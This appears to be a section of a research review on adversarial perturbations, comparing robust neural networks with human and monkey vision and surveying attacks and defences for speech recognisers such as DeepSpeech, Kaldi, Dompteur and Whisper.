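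## Perturbations designed on robust networks, tested on people and monkeys

To people, a perturbation computed on an ordinary network usually looks like faint static, while one computed on a robust network can look like part of an object. If the perturbation is allowed to be large enough, an attack that makes a robust network label a dog as a cat tends to make the picture look more like a cat to people too. Robust networks are therefore better for designing attacks on human vision, and researchers have also used them to attack neurons in monkeys.

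### Why these perturbations look like something

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, traced the difference to what each kind of network relies on. They invented a two-class task in which one strong feature of the input matches the correct class 95% of the time. The input also has a large number $d$ of weak features. Each is mostly random, with a standard deviation of 1, but its mean is shifted towards the correct class by a small amount $\eta$. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but averaging all of them cancels most of the randomness. If $\eta$ is $3/\sqrt{d}$, the average gives the right class 99.9% of the time, so a classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on the weak features.

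With 150,528 weak features, as many as there are values in an ImageNet photograph, $\eta$ is about 0.0077. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by twice that amount in the wrong direction makes them all lean towards the wrong class, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The shift is only 0.015, while the strong feature has a size of 1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature stays 95% accurate. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier that reaches 99% accuracy on clean inputs in this task scores at most 19% under the attack.

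An attack has to change whatever the classifier relies on. It can fool the ordinary classifier with many tiny shifts that would mean nothing to a person, but it has to reverse the strong feature to fool the robust one. If people rely on that feature too, they will see it change.

Nobody can list the features in a real photograph, so Tsipras and colleagues looked for visual signs of them. When they displayed the gradient of each network's loss as an image, it looked like noise for ordinary networks but showed edges and other parts of the object for robust ones. They then used PGD to make adversarial images, allowing far larger perturbations than in training. The images made from ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the originals, while many of those made from robust networks could pass for images of another class.

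The researchers called these experiments exploratory because the evidence was their own impression of the pictures. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that claims about robust networks and human perception still relied mostly on visualisations, and that nobody had yet studied the subject in depth.

More robustness does not always make the gradients more meaningful. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared networks' gradients with an independent estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more probable as a natural image. On CIFAR-10, the resemblance rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell. The paper's explanation is that the best-aligned networks stay accurate but ignore changes that lead away from natural images, so their gradients contain mostly meaningful changes. Networks trained to be too robust lose accuracy, and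 their gradients become less meaningful.

### Nine categories and 200 milliseconds

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, replaced visual impressions with a measurement. They used photographs from nine animal categories (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect), because most people do not know ImageNet's 1,000 fine-grained classes. To compute the perturbations, they used four versions of ResNet50, a common image network, as guides. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph and guide, PGD could compute a perturbation that pushed the guide away from the correct category or towards a chosen wrong one.

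The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no mask before or after it. After a blank screen for another 200 milliseconds, nine labelled buttons appeared in random positions, with no time limit for choosing. Some trials showed a plain blue circle or triangle. Anyone who got those wrong was probably not paying attention, so the researchers used these trials to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected the results for random answers.

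When perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3 had an L2 length of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. Perturbations of the same length from the ordinary network had almost no effect, consistent with the earlier experiments that used ordinary networks.

When perturbations were designed to make an image look like a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. With other starting images, the rate was 51% for pictures of the same categories from a different source, 55% for assorted pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% for random noise. The noise images often looked unconvincing for some categories, but a person who has to choose one of nine animals may need only a hint when the image contains no other object. When the researchers targeted two categories at once, such as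 frog and bird, the perturbations often blended recognisable features of both, rather than simply putting them in different parts of the picture.

The results hardly changed across exposures from 100 to 800 milliseconds, whereas longer viewing had generally helped people in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues.

As the work on gradients would suggest, the network trained at a budget of 3 was the most efficient guide. The one trained at 1 was much less effective, and the one trained at 10 needed slightly larger perturbations for the same effect.

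Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second robust network, which had the same design and training as the guide but started from different random weights. They tested both with perturbations designed on the guide. People typically needed perturbations about twice as large as the network did for their answers to change as often. The gap between people and ordinary networks is far larger. Even the factor of two may overstate people's advantage over the robust network, because the perturbations were better suited to the network than to people.

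The researchers call the altered images "wormholes", because each is a short path from one category to a very different one. Given the 90% result, they think most photographs have a wormhole to some other category nearby. They think the 60% result suggests that not every category is within reach. They treat their figures as lower bounds.

### Is an L2 length of 30 small?

If a change of 30 is small, then people's answers are not stable under small changes, which undermines the first premise of the argument from human perception. If it is large enough to turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, then people who answer "cat" are describing the new picture correctly.

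Gaziv and colleagues gave two reasons for calling their perturbations small. The typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130, and by their estimate people still recognise objects under random perturbations of up to 30. The second reason is weak, because people who tolerate random noise may not tolerate other perturbations of the same length. Random noise of length 30 changes each value in the picture by about 20 brightness steps out of 255, while an attacker can concentrate a perturbation of that length in one part of the picture.

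In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a perturbation of L2 length 19, and the hermit crab in another with a strawberry, using one of length 22. Random noise of the same lengths left the animals easy to recognise. Such replacements are possible in any dataset with small objects, because a short perturbation is enough to cover a small object.

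If two whole photographs lie 130 apart, copying a fraction $f$ of one onto the other produces a perturbation of length about $130\sqrt{f}$. A budget of 30 therefore lets an attacker replace about 5% of the picture, or a square of about 52 × 52 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, which is plenty of room for a recognisable animal's face.

| L2 length | What it corresponds to in a 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|
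| 1.7 | One pixel changed from black to white |
| 3 | Training budget of the most effective guide network |
| 3.9 | Limit set by the crocodile conjecture, 0.01 for every value |
| 6.1 | The most that the usual L∞ budget of 4/255 allows |
| 19 and 22 | Bird replaced with a pineapple, crab with a strawberry |
| 30 | About 90% of human answers leave the original category |
| 48.7 | The most that the 32/255 budget of Elsayed and colleagues allowed |
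| 130 | Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs |

Lee and DiCarlo already knew of this objection. A year earlier, they had co-written a study with Guo and others that cited the pineapple and the strawberry and called fooling people with an L2 budget above 20 "trivially feasible". An attacker can paste in an object without using any model of human vision.

As a control in the 2023 experiment, Gaziv and colleagues blended each starting photograph with a random photograph from the target category, limiting the change to the same L2 length. For a typical pair, a budget of 30 allows a mixture of about 77% original and 23% target. People named the target category no more often than for the unaltered photograph. Moving an image a distance of 30 towards a real cat is therefore not enough to make people see a cat, so the changes made using the robust network must have been much more effective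 than blending.

Blending is a weak comparison, however, because it spreads a faint copy of the target over the whole picture, while Tramèr and colleagues concentrated their change on the object. A stronger control would have pasted a small, clear animal into the photograph at the same budget, but Gaziv and colleagues did not report one. Their results at a budget of 30 show that robust networks can be used to find efficient ways to change what people see, but not that people misjudge pictures whose content has stayed the same.

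The smaller perturbations are more informative. With the best guide, people began to choose the target more than 10% of the time at a length of about 9, compared with about 47 for blending. At a length of 9, the pasting calculation gives a square of only about 16 × 16 pixels, which is hardly enough to show an animal. So the network was probably doing something more sophisticated than pasting, although the effect on people at that length was modest.

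The crocodile conjecture survives as well, because 30 is nearly eight times the greatest L2 length that it covers.

### When a network is too steady

Tramèr and colleagues' argument also changes what engineers should want from a machine. For an image $x$, let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the length of the shortest perturbation that makes people give the image another label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{people give } x+\delta \text{ a different label from } x\}$$

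A network that keeps its answer everywhere within a budget larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ must be wrong about some images, because it keeps the old label after the object has changed. If the budget is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a slightly larger perturbation that people would ignore may still change the network's answer. $\varepsilon^*(x)$ also differs between images. It is low for a photograph of a small bird and presumably much higher for a photograph filled by an elephant, so any fixed budget will be too large for some pictures and too small for others.

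Replacing L2 or L∞ with a perfect measure of distance would be as hard as solving the original recognition problem. A perfect measure would always place images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, so anyone who had it could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that networks can be too steady on MNIST, the only standard image benchmark on which networks had become robust to large perturbations. Their program took a handwritten digit, found a similar-looking example of another digit, and moved the first towards the second within an L∞ budget. They also edited 50 digits by hand under the same limits. Forty people labelled the results, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit. At a budget of 0.4, attacks succeeded for 37% of the program's images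 and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

Robust networks agreed with people's new labels less often than an ordinary network did on the images that people had come to label differently. At a budget of 0.3, the ordinary network agreed on 33% of the program's successful images, while a network adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none.

The clearest case is a network whose designers had proved that it gives at least 87% of test digits their original label under every perturbation of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images with that perturbation limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it matched people's 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof was sound, but it covered only the original label, which was wrong whenever the perturbation had really changed the digit.

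A network can be this insensitive and still score well on ordinary tests because benchmark images are less varied than what people see in the world. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is a fairly good clue to whether it shows an 8, and that small perturbations don't change that number much. A network can use such a clue without detecting the digit's shape. Rotating and shifting the training images made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than the ordinary network.

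Built-in rejection is therefore desirable only for perturbations that don't change the content. When the content changes, a good classifier should change its answer. Some attacked benchmark images no longer show their original class, so a perfect score is the wrong goal.

### Attacking neurons in a monkey

Guo and colleagues measured the effect of an attack inside the visual system, rather than relying on people's answers, as behavioural experiments do. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of a macaque. IT is the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects, and it corresponds roughly to the layer of a network just before the final decision. Each site picks up the electrical spikes of the neurons near one electrode, so it can combine the activity of several cells.

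For each site $i$, they wanted to know how far the worst perturbation of a given length could move the response:

$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \left|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\right|\right]$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the site's response to image $x$, and the average is over many images. Dividing by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of the site's responses to different unaltered photographs, puts spikes per second and the arbitrary units of an artificial network on the same scale. A result of 1 means the worst perturbation shifts the site's response by one standard deviation on average.

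To get gradients, the researchers built a model of the sites. They started with a robust ResNet50 and attached 21 outputs, one for each site. Then they repeated the same steps each day for six days:

1. They used PGD on the model to find perturbations that should raise or lower each site's response as much as possible.
2. They showed the monkey the original and perturbed images for 100 milliseconds each, in random order, and counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each image appeared.
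3. They trained the whole model on the new recordings and used the improved model to compute the next day's perturbations.

This is an adaptive attack on a living visual system. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest perturbations, with an L2 length of 1, grew by a factor of 2.7. By the end, they changed the sites' responses much more than random noise or blending with another photograph did.

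The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than comparable units in an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust networks, both trained with an L2 budget of 3. These results support the usual belief that primate vision is much more robust than a machine's only when the machine is the ordinary network.

Small perturbations could also override a site's category preferences. IT sites typically respond strongly to some categories and weakly to others, and neuroscientists have long used these preferences to describe them. On average, a perturbation with a length of about 4 made a site respond as strongly to a photograph from its least preferred category as to an unaltered one from its most preferred category. At a length of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered photographs from the most preferred category.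 The perturbed pictures usually did not look like members of that category.

The monkey's figure is a lower bound because the formula requires the worst perturbation that exists, and the researchers could test only those that their imperfect model found. A better model could reveal greater sensitivity, but the perturbations already found would still count. For the network units, the researchers used white-box attacks and took the best result from 100 starting points.

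The second reason is how Guo and colleagues handled random variation. Neurons respond slightly differently each time, so averaging the size of every change would count noise as sensitivity. They instead counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative if it didn't. Suppose the model predicts a rise for ten images, but eight responses rise by 5 spikes and two fall by 5. The average size of the real change is 5 spikes, but this method gives 3. Noise tends to cancel out under this method, but the effect is underestimated whenever the model gets the direction wrong.

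Both reasons strengthen the conclusion that these sites are no more robust than units in the robust networks. But the conclusion covers only 21 sites in one animal, and it concerns individual responses rather than decisions, so it does not show that the monkey would misidentify anything.

### How behaviour could be steadier than a single site

Guo and colleagues also asked people to compare two images, each shown for 100 milliseconds, and say whether they were identical. When one image had a perturbation of length 1, designed for the monkey's sites, people were right 51% of the time, where chance was 50%. They were right 97.4% of the time on pairs of entirely different images, so they were paying attention. A change that people could hardly detect therefore shifted the activity of neurons deep in a monkey's visual system.

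Guo and colleagues suggested two possible explanations. Either object recognition is less robust than it appears and nobody has yet found the right perturbations, or some unknown mechanism corrects errors across the population of neurons or at a later stage of processing. The 2023 experiments support the first explanation to some extent, but mostly with perturbations large enough that they may have changed the picture's content. For smaller perturbations, it is still unclear why behaviour seems steady when the responses of single neural sites do not.

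One possible explanation is that decisions depend on many neurons. Suppose a decision adds up the activity of 1,000 neural sites, each varying independently from photograph to photograph with a standard deviation of 1. The total then has a standard deviation of about 32. An attack that moves one site by 3 shifts the total by less than a tenth of its standard deviation, so the decision will rarely change. But an attack that moves every site by just 0.1 in the harmful direction shifts the total by 100, about three times its standard deviation. Combining many neurons therefore doesn't protect a decision from an attack that targets the decision itself, even though it protects against an attack on a single neuron.

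In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tested how freely image changes can shift the responses of a group of neural sites. On the first day of each experiment, they recorded responses from about ten IT sites in a macaque and fitted a robust ResNet50 to them. Overnight, they used the model to design image changes meant to raise responses at some sites and leave the rest unchanged, and tested them on the second day. They ran six such experiments in three monkeys.

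In tests that targeted combinations of sites, the responses typically moved 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction. For comparison, the weakest and strongest responses to an ordinary set of photographs differ by about four standard deviations. The intended shift was about 2.6 times as large as the unintended one. Some combinations were much easier to move than others, and the model predicted their order fairly well, but it consistently overestimated the effects in the monkeys. As a demonstration, the team chose 11 patterns of activity across six sites that together drew the MIT logo, and the average responses formed a recognisable version of it.

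The altered photographs looked almost unchanged to the researchers, who suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept. This would mean that later brain areas ignore some differences between those states, and it would explain how behaviour stays steady while responses at individual sites change a lot. It is still a conjecture, because neither monkeys nor people were tested on what they saw. The procedure also limited unwanted effects on other sites rather than the size of the pixel changes, so there is no L2 budget for comparing the result directly with the behavioural experiments. Ten sites are also a tiny sample of IT, which has about 10 million neurons.

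Averaging over time might help the attacker. The unintended shifts pointed in different directions for different images, so they partly cancelled when the researchers averaged over several images. The intended shift did not cancel, and it became 4.9 times as large as the unintended one. A later brain area that averaged over a second or two would therefore receive the intended shift with less of the unintended shift mixed in, as long as the attacker designed a new change for each image.

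Noise in the neurons might also protect behaviour from small perturbations. The monkey experiments with groups of sites showed each image about 40 times to get a reliable average, but someone who glances at a picture once has only one noisy response from each neuron, so a small shift could get lost. However, noise that differs from neuron to neuron cancels when the brain combines many neurons. Noise also does not remove a consistent bias, and Veerabadran and colleagues measured such biases in people at small perturbation budgets. None of these monkey experiments tested whether noise protects behaviour.

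Feedback from later brain areas might correct an early error, and Guo and colleagues could have missed this because they stopped counting spikes 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. The best behavioural evidence suggests that it does not. If feedback needed time to repair the percept, people should have done better with viewing times of 800 milliseconds than 100, but Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found little difference. However, their perturbations were large enough to add recognisable features, which feedback would not be expected to remove. A fair test would vary the viewing time with much smaller perturbations.

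### Predicting neurons and controlling them

These experiments all used robust networks to model the monkey's brain, so they don't show how much adversarial training contributed. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one. In two macaques, they recorded from IT areas that respond strongly to faces, and fitted both networks to the responses to 800 photographs. The two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

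The researchers then chose the five most reliable sites and used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 graded steps, intended to move a site's response from below its starting level to above it. In the first monkey, the average correlation between the intended and actual responses was 0.86 for images from the robust network and 0.47 for images from the ordinary one. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. The researchers also made controversial stimuli, for which one network predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the sites' actual responses.

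Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a wider version of the experiment, with five macaques, three visual areas and ten networks. Adversarially trained networks of two different designs controlled neurons most consistently. Their images tended to change shapes, while those from other networks tended to change textures. Reznik and colleagues report that a larger 2026 study by Prince and colleagues found stronger neural control with adversarially trained networks than with non-robust ones. Reznik and colleagues also warn that perturbations can transfer from a network to a brain that it only partly matches, so successful control does not show that robust networks and people agree about categories. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports that perturbations from ordinary networks transfer poorly even to networks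 of a different design.

A network can predict a neuron well and still fail to control it. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that this happens because natural images vary little in some respects, especially in their finest detail. If a feature hardly varies across photographs, a model can give it a badly wrong weight and still predict almost perfectly.

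For example, suppose a neuron responds only to feature A, which has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs. A model gives A the correct weight of 1 but also gives a weight of 5 to feature B, which has a standard deviation of only 0.01. On photographs, the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.999 with the neuron's responses. If we use the model to design a change of length 1 that should raise the response as much as possible, most of the change goes into B because B has the larger weight. The model predicts a rise of 5.1, but the neuron's response rises by only 0.2.

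According to Wang and colleagues, the networks that failed to control neurons tended to produce changes in fine detail. Some of them could still predict which images from other networks would control neurons, as the theory implies, because those images stayed closer to natural ones and the badly weighted features hardly varied. The same reasoning might explain why perturbations from ordinary networks have so little effect on people. Because an ordinary network is sensitive to fine detail, an attacker can use most of the allowed perturbation on changes that barely affect human vision.

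## Hearing: changes in sound that people ignore and machines do not

The limits of eyesight explain human stability only for the smallest changes to images. Sound allows a clearer test of such limits, because psychologists have measured which sounds people can hear. Formats such as MP3 use those measurements to discard parts of a recording. Researchers have used them to hide perturbations from listeners, and to build a speech recogniser that discards whatever listeners cannot hear.

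### From a waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements from a microphone, usually 16,000 per second in speech recognition. Ten seconds of speech therefore has 160,000 values, slightly more than an ImageNet photograph has. The recogniser cuts this list into short frames, measures each frame's energy at each frequency, and passes the result to a neural network.

DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser of the late 2010s, uses 50 frames for each second of audio. For each frame, its network gives a probability to every letter, to the space and to a "blank". A decoding step then searches for the most likely text by merging repeated letters and deleting the blanks. The frames h, h, e, l, l, blank, l, o become "hello", and the blank preserves the double l. Many other sequences of frames also give "hello", so the probability of the word is the sum of the probabilities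 of all the sequences that produce it.

Other recognisers work differently. In Kaldi, a widely used toolkit, the network estimates which speech sound each frame contains, and a separate model of word sequences finds the most probable sentence. Whisper, released by OpenAI in 2022, writes its transcript piece by piece, as a chatbot writes an answer. In all three systems, an attacker who knows the network can compute how each value in the recording affects the output.

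The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words that a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken. Added words can push it above 100%.

### Small in decibels

Engineers usually give the size of a sound perturbation in decibels (dB) relative to the speech. Every 20 dB is a factor of 10 in amplitude and 100 in energy, so a perturbation 40 dB below the speech has a hundredth of its amplitude and a ten-thousandth of its energy.

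*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that a small perturbation can make a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence, even one that doesn't sound like the original. Earlier attempts had worked only when the two sounded alike, and researchers had wrongly suspected that speech recognisers were much harder to control than image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, picked ten wrong sentences for each, and used a white-box attack to make DeepSpeech output them. The attack succeeded every time, with every letter correct. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 dB below that of the speech, or about 1/35 of its amplitude, which Carlini and Wagner compare to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Most of the perturbations were between 15 and 45 dB below the speech. The same kind of attack also made DeepSpeech transcribe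 classical music as sentences, and speech as silence.

These perturbations were quiet, but people could often hear them. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) explains that limiting the size of each value suits hearing poorly, because the ear responds to energy, and speech can completely hide a fairly large perturbation. The paper instead limits the ratio of the speech's energy to the perturbation's. Even that ratio is only a rough guide to audibility, which also depends on when the energy occurs and at what frequencies.

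### How one sound hides another

Some sounds are too faint to hear even in silence, and the faintest audible level is much higher for very low and very high tones. A louder sound at a nearby frequency raises this threshold. A louder sound at the same frequency just beforehand also raises it, because the ear takes up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover. These last two effects are called psychoacoustic masking.

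Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a set of formulas for masking by frequency. Suppose a tone of 1,000 Hz sounds at 80 dB, on a scale where the faintest audible sounds are near 0, and a second tone sounds at 1,100 Hz. The formulas give the level below which nobody should hear the second tone:

1. In silence, people can hear a 1,100 Hz tone from about 3 dB upwards.
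2. At its own frequency, the 80 dB tone hides anything more than 8.4 dB weaker than itself, so the threshold there is 71.6 dB.
3. Masking weakens with distance. The ear's own frequency scale, measured in units called Bark, puts 1,100 Hz about 0.62 Bark above 1,000 Hz. For a tone this loud, the threshold falls by 12.2 dB per Bark going upwards, which makes 7.5 dB here.
4. The threshold at 1,100 Hz is therefore 80 − 8.4 − 7.5, or about 64 dB.

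A 60 dB tone at 1,100 Hz is easy to hear on its own but inaudible when an 80 dB tone plays at a nearby frequency. With the same 80 dB tone playing, a tone at 2,000 Hz can be heard once it exceeds about 16 dB. A perturbation 20 dB below the main sound can therefore be inaudible at one frequency, while one 60 dB below it is audible at another.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used such thresholds to attack Kaldi. They asked 22 people, none of them native English speakers, to transcribe original and altered recordings of difficult newspaper sentences. The word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions. Nobody wrote down any part of the hidden sentences except short common words, such as "is" and "the", that were also in the originals.

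Hiding the perturbation made the attack harder. After the same amount of computation, Kaldi's word error rate, measured against the attacker's sentence, was about 2% with no thresholds, 36% when the perturbation could exceed them by up to 20 dB, and more than 100% when it could not exceed them at all. At every setting, longer searches still made Kaldi output the attacker's exact sentence in at least 91 of 100 cases. People who heard the original and altered versions side by side usually rated the original as better.

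Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a more modern recogniser built as a single network, and got exactly the sentence they wanted from all 1,000 recordings. Lingvo had transcribed only 58.6% of the clean recordings without an error. They then tested how well the perturbations were hidden:

| Question to listeners | Carlini and Wagner's perturbations | Masked perturbations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
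| Does this recording contain any noise? | 66% yes | 23% yes | 19% yes for clean recordings |
| Which of these two is the original? | 82% correct | 66% correct | 50% by guessing |
| Are these two recordings identical? | 24% yes | 76% yes | 85% yes for truly identical pairs |

People who heard one recording at a time could not reliably tell a masked perturbation from a clean recording, but some noticed a difference when they could compare the two. Perturbations are even harder to hide when a loudspeaker has to play them into a room. Qin and colleagues made perturbations that worked about half the time in simulated rooms, but 83% of listeners heard noise in them, compared with 6% for clean recordings. Protopopov (2026) reports in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* that people can still typically hear over-the-air attacks.

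Masking gives better evidence of human stability than transfer attacks with photographs. Masking thresholds come from experiments in which people listen for a sound and cannot detect it, so they should apply to any perturbation that stays below them, whichever system the attacker used. However, the thresholds are averages, mostly for simple sounds, and the side-by-side tests show that people can still detect some perturbations that the formulas should hide. Masking also cannot explain why people still understand speech when they can hear the perturbation.

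### What people can make out in apparent noise

Asking listeners to transcribe what they hear is a demanding test, because someone who catches only part of a message may write nothing. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) argued that such tests make people and machines look more different than they are. They studied an older attack that mangles a spoken command by removing everything a particular speech recogniser doesn't use. The recogniser still transcribes the command, but people hear something like noise. In the original experiments with the strongest version of this attack, no listener could transcribe the commands.

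Lepori and Firestone recruited 100 people for each of five experiments and let them choose between two answers, so that guessing would give 50%:

- People heard a mangled phrase forwards and backwards, and picked the version that contained English 70.6% of the time.
- When they heard one clip at a time, they correctly judged whether it was speech 62.2% of the time.
- They heard a familiar phrase without its last word, such as "laughter is the best", and chose the right ending 67.6% of the time.
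- In a repeat of that test, the two endings appeared only after the clip had finished. People chose correctly 67.8% of the time, and 69.8% of the time when they had played the clip just once.
- They heard a sum such as "six minus two" and chose the right answer 64.6% of the time.

The sums are the most convincing part, because mishearing one word usually makes the answer wrong. Someone who caught only "plus" or "minus" could improve their guess by choosing the larger or the smaller number, but people were still right 67.8% of the time on sums where this strategy gives the wrong answer.

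These results show that people hear more than noise, but they still seem to miss most of the speech. If people either understood a clip or guessed, 64.6% correct means they understood about 29% of the sums. The phrases with missing endings were also the 20 that earlier participants had found easiest to recognise as speech.

The clips are also speech distorted until it sounds like noise, rather than speech with a small perturbation, so they are closer to the fooling images that Zhou and Firestone showed people. Lepori and Firestone accept that people would find commands hidden inside ordinary speech much harder to decipher. Their criticism of free transcription still applies to the test by Schönherr and colleagues. Asking listeners to choose between the hidden sentence and another one might have revealed a small bias, as forced choices did for photographs.

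People's advantage also shrinks as the change gets louder. *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) compared people with five speech recognisers on speech overlaid with another sound. At the quietest level, people's word error rate rose from 7% on clean speech to 10%, while DeepSpeech's rose from 13% to 35% and Kaldi's from 32% to 48%. At the loudest level, people's error rate was 77%, compared with 87% for the best recogniser.

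### A recogniser that discards what people cannot hear

Masking suggests a way to give a machine one of the limits of human hearing: delete the inaudible parts of a recording before recognition starts, so that a perturbation has to be audible to have any effect. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, modified Kaldi in this way. Their system, also called Dompteur, divides the sound into cells, each covering a short time and a narrow range of frequencies, and applies a simple rule:

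$$T(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi \\ S(n,k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is the level of the incoming sound at time $n$ and frequency $k$, $H$ is the hearing threshold there, and $T$ is what the network receives. With $\Phi = 0$, the filter deletes what an average person could not hear. A positive $\Phi$ raises every threshold by $\Phi$ decibels. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, where there is little speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues then trained the recogniser from scratch on filtered recordings.

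Filtering reduced accuracy only slightly at $\Phi = 0$, where Dompteur had a word error rate of 6.10% on clean newspaper sentences, compared with 5.90% for ordinary Kaldi. At $\Phi = 14$, Dompteur's error rate was 7.83%. Ordinary Kaldi's error rate rose to 8.74% on the filtered recordings, so it had been relying partly on sounds that people cannot hear. These sounds resemble the weak features in the classification task of Tsipras and colleagues.

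Attacks designed to stay below the masking thresholds worked on 37 of 50 recordings against ordinary Kaldi, but on none against Dompteur. Eisenhofer and colleagues then built an adaptive attack, using full knowledge of the system and setting no limit on the added noise, and used it to make Dompteur transcribe the same 50 recordings as one fixed sentence.

| System and attack | Successes out of 50 | Average level of speech relative to perturbation |
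|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack hidden by masking | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack not hidden | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | – |

A negative number means that the perturbation was stronger than the speech. At −15.6 dB, it had about 36 times as much energy.

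At $\Phi = 0$, the setting that imitates human hearing, every attack succeeded, and the perturbations were only 2.4 dB stronger than those from an attack on ordinary Kaldi that was not designed to hide them. When the starting recordings were music, the attack did slightly better against Dompteur than against ordinary Kaldi, with 50 successes instead of 45 and less added noise.

Dompteur's impressive results come from settings that delete sounds people can hear. In the two-tone example, $\Phi = 12$ raises the threshold at 1,100 Hz from 64 to 76 dB, so the filter would remove a 70 dB tone that people can hear. Dompteur's protection at that setting therefore does not come from copying the ear. Eisenhofer and colleagues also report that attackers had to add 24.33 dB more noise on average, but this average includes only the two attacks that worked at $\Phi = 12$.

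The zero at $\Phi = 14$ does not show built-in rejection either. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that, with no limit on loudness, an attacker could simply play the desired sentence, so the zero reflects a weakness in their attack. The attack may fail partly because it gets no gradient from any cell the filter has emptied, and so has no indication of when making that cell louder would help. This is a form of gradient masking. The noise levels in the table are likewise only what this attack needed, and a better one might need less.

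Dompteur rejects some inaudible perturbations but lets others through. A sound that falls entirely in deleted cells cannot change the transcript. But the filter compares the total sound in each cell with the threshold, so if speech at 1,000 Hz has a level of 80 dB, its cell passes through, together with any perturbation at the same frequency. A perturbation of 60 dB there could change the amplitude by up to 10%, although the masking formulas count it as inaudible. A cell just under the threshold is also sensitive, because a tiny increase switches it from zero to its full value.

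Eisenhofer and colleagues accept that attacks using audible sound will succeed, and want people to notice them. In 2018, Schönherr and colleagues already expected that training a recogniser on MP3 recordings would only move the weakness into the audible range.

In a listening test of whether people notice the perturbations, 355 participants rated the sound quality of six versions of each recording, including the clean original and a deliberately bad one. For speech, the version people heard accounted for about 82% of the variation in their ratings. The perturbations were clearly audible, but the ratings don't show which words people heard. If they still understood the original sentence, human hearing has a further source of stability that Dompteur lacks, but if they heard the attacker's sentence, the recogniser was right to transcribe it. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe the second outcome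 as the eventual goal, with attacks succeeding only when they change the recording so much that a person hears the new message too.

### Whisper and other recent systems

Whisper's designers instead sought robustness by training it on roughly 680,000 hours of varied recordings. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) tests Whisper under random noise and white-box attack, and compares it with a SpeechBrain recogniser trained on a single collection of audiobooks. The table gives word error rates for that recogniser and three multilingual Whisper models.

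| Recogniser | Clean speech | Random noise as strong as the speech | Attack 35 dB below the speech | Attack 40 dB below the speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% | 63.2% |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% | 96.1% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 61.5% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% | 34.1% |

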